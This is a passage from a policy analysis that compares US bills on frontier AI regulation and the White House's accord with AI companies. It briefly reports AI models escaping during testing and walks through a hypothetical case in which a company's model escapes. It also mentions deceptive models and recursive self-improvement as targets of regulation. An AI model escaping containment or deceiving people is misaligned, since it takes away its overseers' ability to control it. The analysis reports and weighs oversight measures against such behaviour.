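The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original in July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the count would include both the original training run and later substantial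 modifications, which partly addresses the fine-tuning problem.

Duties under the July version also increased with a developer's size. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, describes a "large" developer as one with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such a company would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The July version would also have overridden state law in three areas. Trahan's revised version would keep stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

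Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

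The table sets these beside the Sanders–Casar bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, and H.R. 9323, a House bill for a different AI department.

| Bill | Regulator | Trigger | Approval before release | Power to pause | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | New Cabinet department | 10^25 operations or more | Yes, plus a charter and a pre-development plan | The statute itself starts the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | No override reported |
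| FRONTIER (revised) | New regulator in Commerce | More than 10^26 operations in the July version | No general approval reported; outside organizations evaluate models | Government can block dangerous models | Not reported | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR | New regulator in Commerce | Advanced models; number not reported | Yes | Government can block dangerous models | Not reported | Stronger state laws survive |
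| SAFE AI (draft) | New regulator in Commerce, with evaluators inside companies | Frontier models; number not reported | Government tests before internal or external use, and can block release | Emergency orders to halt; limits on the growth of capabilities | Civil penalties; liability for harm to third parties | Stronger state laws survive |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department program | More than 10^26 operations | No, but developers must take part in testing | Only bars release by developers that don't take part | At least $1 million a day | Not addressed |
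| H.R. 9323 | New Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The main difference between the Sanders–Casar bill and the others is that companies would have to stay paused if the secretary of the new AI department never wrote a rule. Under the SAFE AI Act, they could keep building larger models unless the commerce secretary used the powers in the act. This is the best argument for the sponsors' design under a president who dislikes regulation, since the other bills rely on that president's appointees to slow or stop development.

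Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to learn about advanced AI before it decides how to regulate it. Their bill, S. 2938, would require developers to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But a developer could take part in the testing program, do badly on every test and still release its model. The ban on deployment covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it would not have stopped the summer's escapes during testing. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is small for a leading company, since leaving 100,000 rented H100s idle would cost about five times as much.

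H.R. 9323 is the only rival in the table that would also create a department. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323* (2026) records that the bill's sponsor introduced it on June 15 and that it went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. A department could do little more than house existing programs, so the similar name is weak evidence that the bill's supporters would accept a pause.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest of these proposals to what Sanders and Casar want. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills, and the first to deal directly with the pace of development and recursive self-improvement. The regulator could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That would achieve much of what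 Casar wants from a "skinny bill" on self-improvement, without making it a crime to possess a model that can deceive people.

Its main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, they would take effect on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before Trump's term ends. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, developers would need only about a fifth as much by then as when the bill became law.

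Several narrower bills would not restrict AI development unless something went wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is the sponsor of the measure that would let Homeland Security shut down models in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, would produce only voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, Common Dreams reported. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Commerce Department's AI testing center track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. It would give Congress better evidence for a ban on self-improvement but no power to enforce one.

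Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Such a bill would be at odds with Amodei's appeal in September for the government to make a slowdown binding on everyone.

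### The White House alternative

Trump has chosen to work through an agreement with AI companies, and in September he signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with company heads. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the accord involves six frontier developers and that the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put it into practice. Trump habitually calls all AI "super intelligence", so neither the accord nor the task force implies a ban on what the Sanders–Casar bill calls superintelligence.

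Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. At the task force's request, the president's science advisers will report on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on control of models. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

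The department in the Sanders–Casar bill would have legal powers that this task force lacks. Suppose the hypothetical company Alder discovered that a model had escaped during testing. Under the accord, it would be expected to tell the government promptly and fix the problem. The task force's leaders have warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated", but Trump calls the accord "morally binding", and courts cannot enforce a moral duty. Under the bill, the department could supervise the removal of the model's dangerous capabilities and refuse to approve its release, and prosecutors could charge anyone who had recklessly broken the law. A new president could drop the accord on the first day in office, but only Congress could abolish the department.

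The informal approach has been more demanding than "morally binding" suggests, though. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests that the White House already has a say in major releases. Companies have good reason to comply, because the government is a large customer and has shown with Anthropic that it will punish a supplier that refuses its terms. The task force also set its auditor deadline within two months of adopting its charter, while the department might take a year or more to open.

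What the White House will do after February is less certain. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards, according to Daws. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel its members. Clayton knows the model well from running the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the brokers' authority. Expulsion is a serious threat to brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong, but an AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep training models. Casar objects to companies setting limits by their own tolerance for risk, and would presumably object to their doing it as a group.

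### The bill's prospects

The Sanders–Casar bill will almost certainly expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends and all bills that have not become law lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number. Reason's November article listed its current Senate number as S. 5493. Cappelletti and Roll Call named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar, and there has been no sign of a committee hearing or vote. In his call for safety talks with China, issued the same day, Ro Khanna did not mention supporting the bill.

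Even much less ambitious AI bills have stalled. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Democrats will control both chambers from January, which removes one obstacle. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings, and their leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. Sanders and Casar could therefore get a serious hearing for the pause, with AI executives testifying under oath. A House version might need hearings in several committees, since Oversight handles new departments, Judiciary handles crimes, and Energy and Commerce handles much of technology policy.

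However, a Democratic majority would not ensure that the bill passes. Casar's Progressive Caucus has about 100 members, fewer than half of the 218 votes needed to pass a bill when every House member votes. Other Democrats, including Trahan, Schiff, Jacobs and Beyer, have their own proposals. Supporters of the pause would also need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

Some Republicans might be open to the bill. Hawley and Maloy have backed AI safety bills, and Sanders attended a conference on AI in September with Bannon and other Republicans. But Hawley has proposed testing advanced AI, and Maloy favors "clear rules" and outside checks. Neither proposal would stop all large training runs on the day it became law.

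If the bill passed anyway, Trump would probably veto it. To override him, supporters would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, his veto of the annual defense bill for 2021, which members of both parties regarded as essential.

The defense bill is a more promising route for parts of the proposal than for the whole. Congress passes one every year, and sponsors often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. Mandatory testing or incident reporting could fit, particularly if the White House had already asked companies for something similar. A nationwide halt to advanced AI training would put the defense bill at risk, so the bill's managers would have strong reason to keep it out.

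Casar seems to be planning for the smaller "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement. He could introduce it separately or press for its main idea to be included in the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text. The second route would give him a Republican partner from the start, but he would have to leave limits to a regulator's discretion instead of having them written into the law.

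The full bill's first realistic chance of becoming law is after January 20, 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or both parties turn sharply against him on AI. Cappelletti expects AI to become more prominent in the presidential campaign before then, and possible candidates such as Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California were already announcing AI measures in September. A bill revived in 2029 would probably need a new threshold, since much more capable models would by then fall below 10^25 operations.
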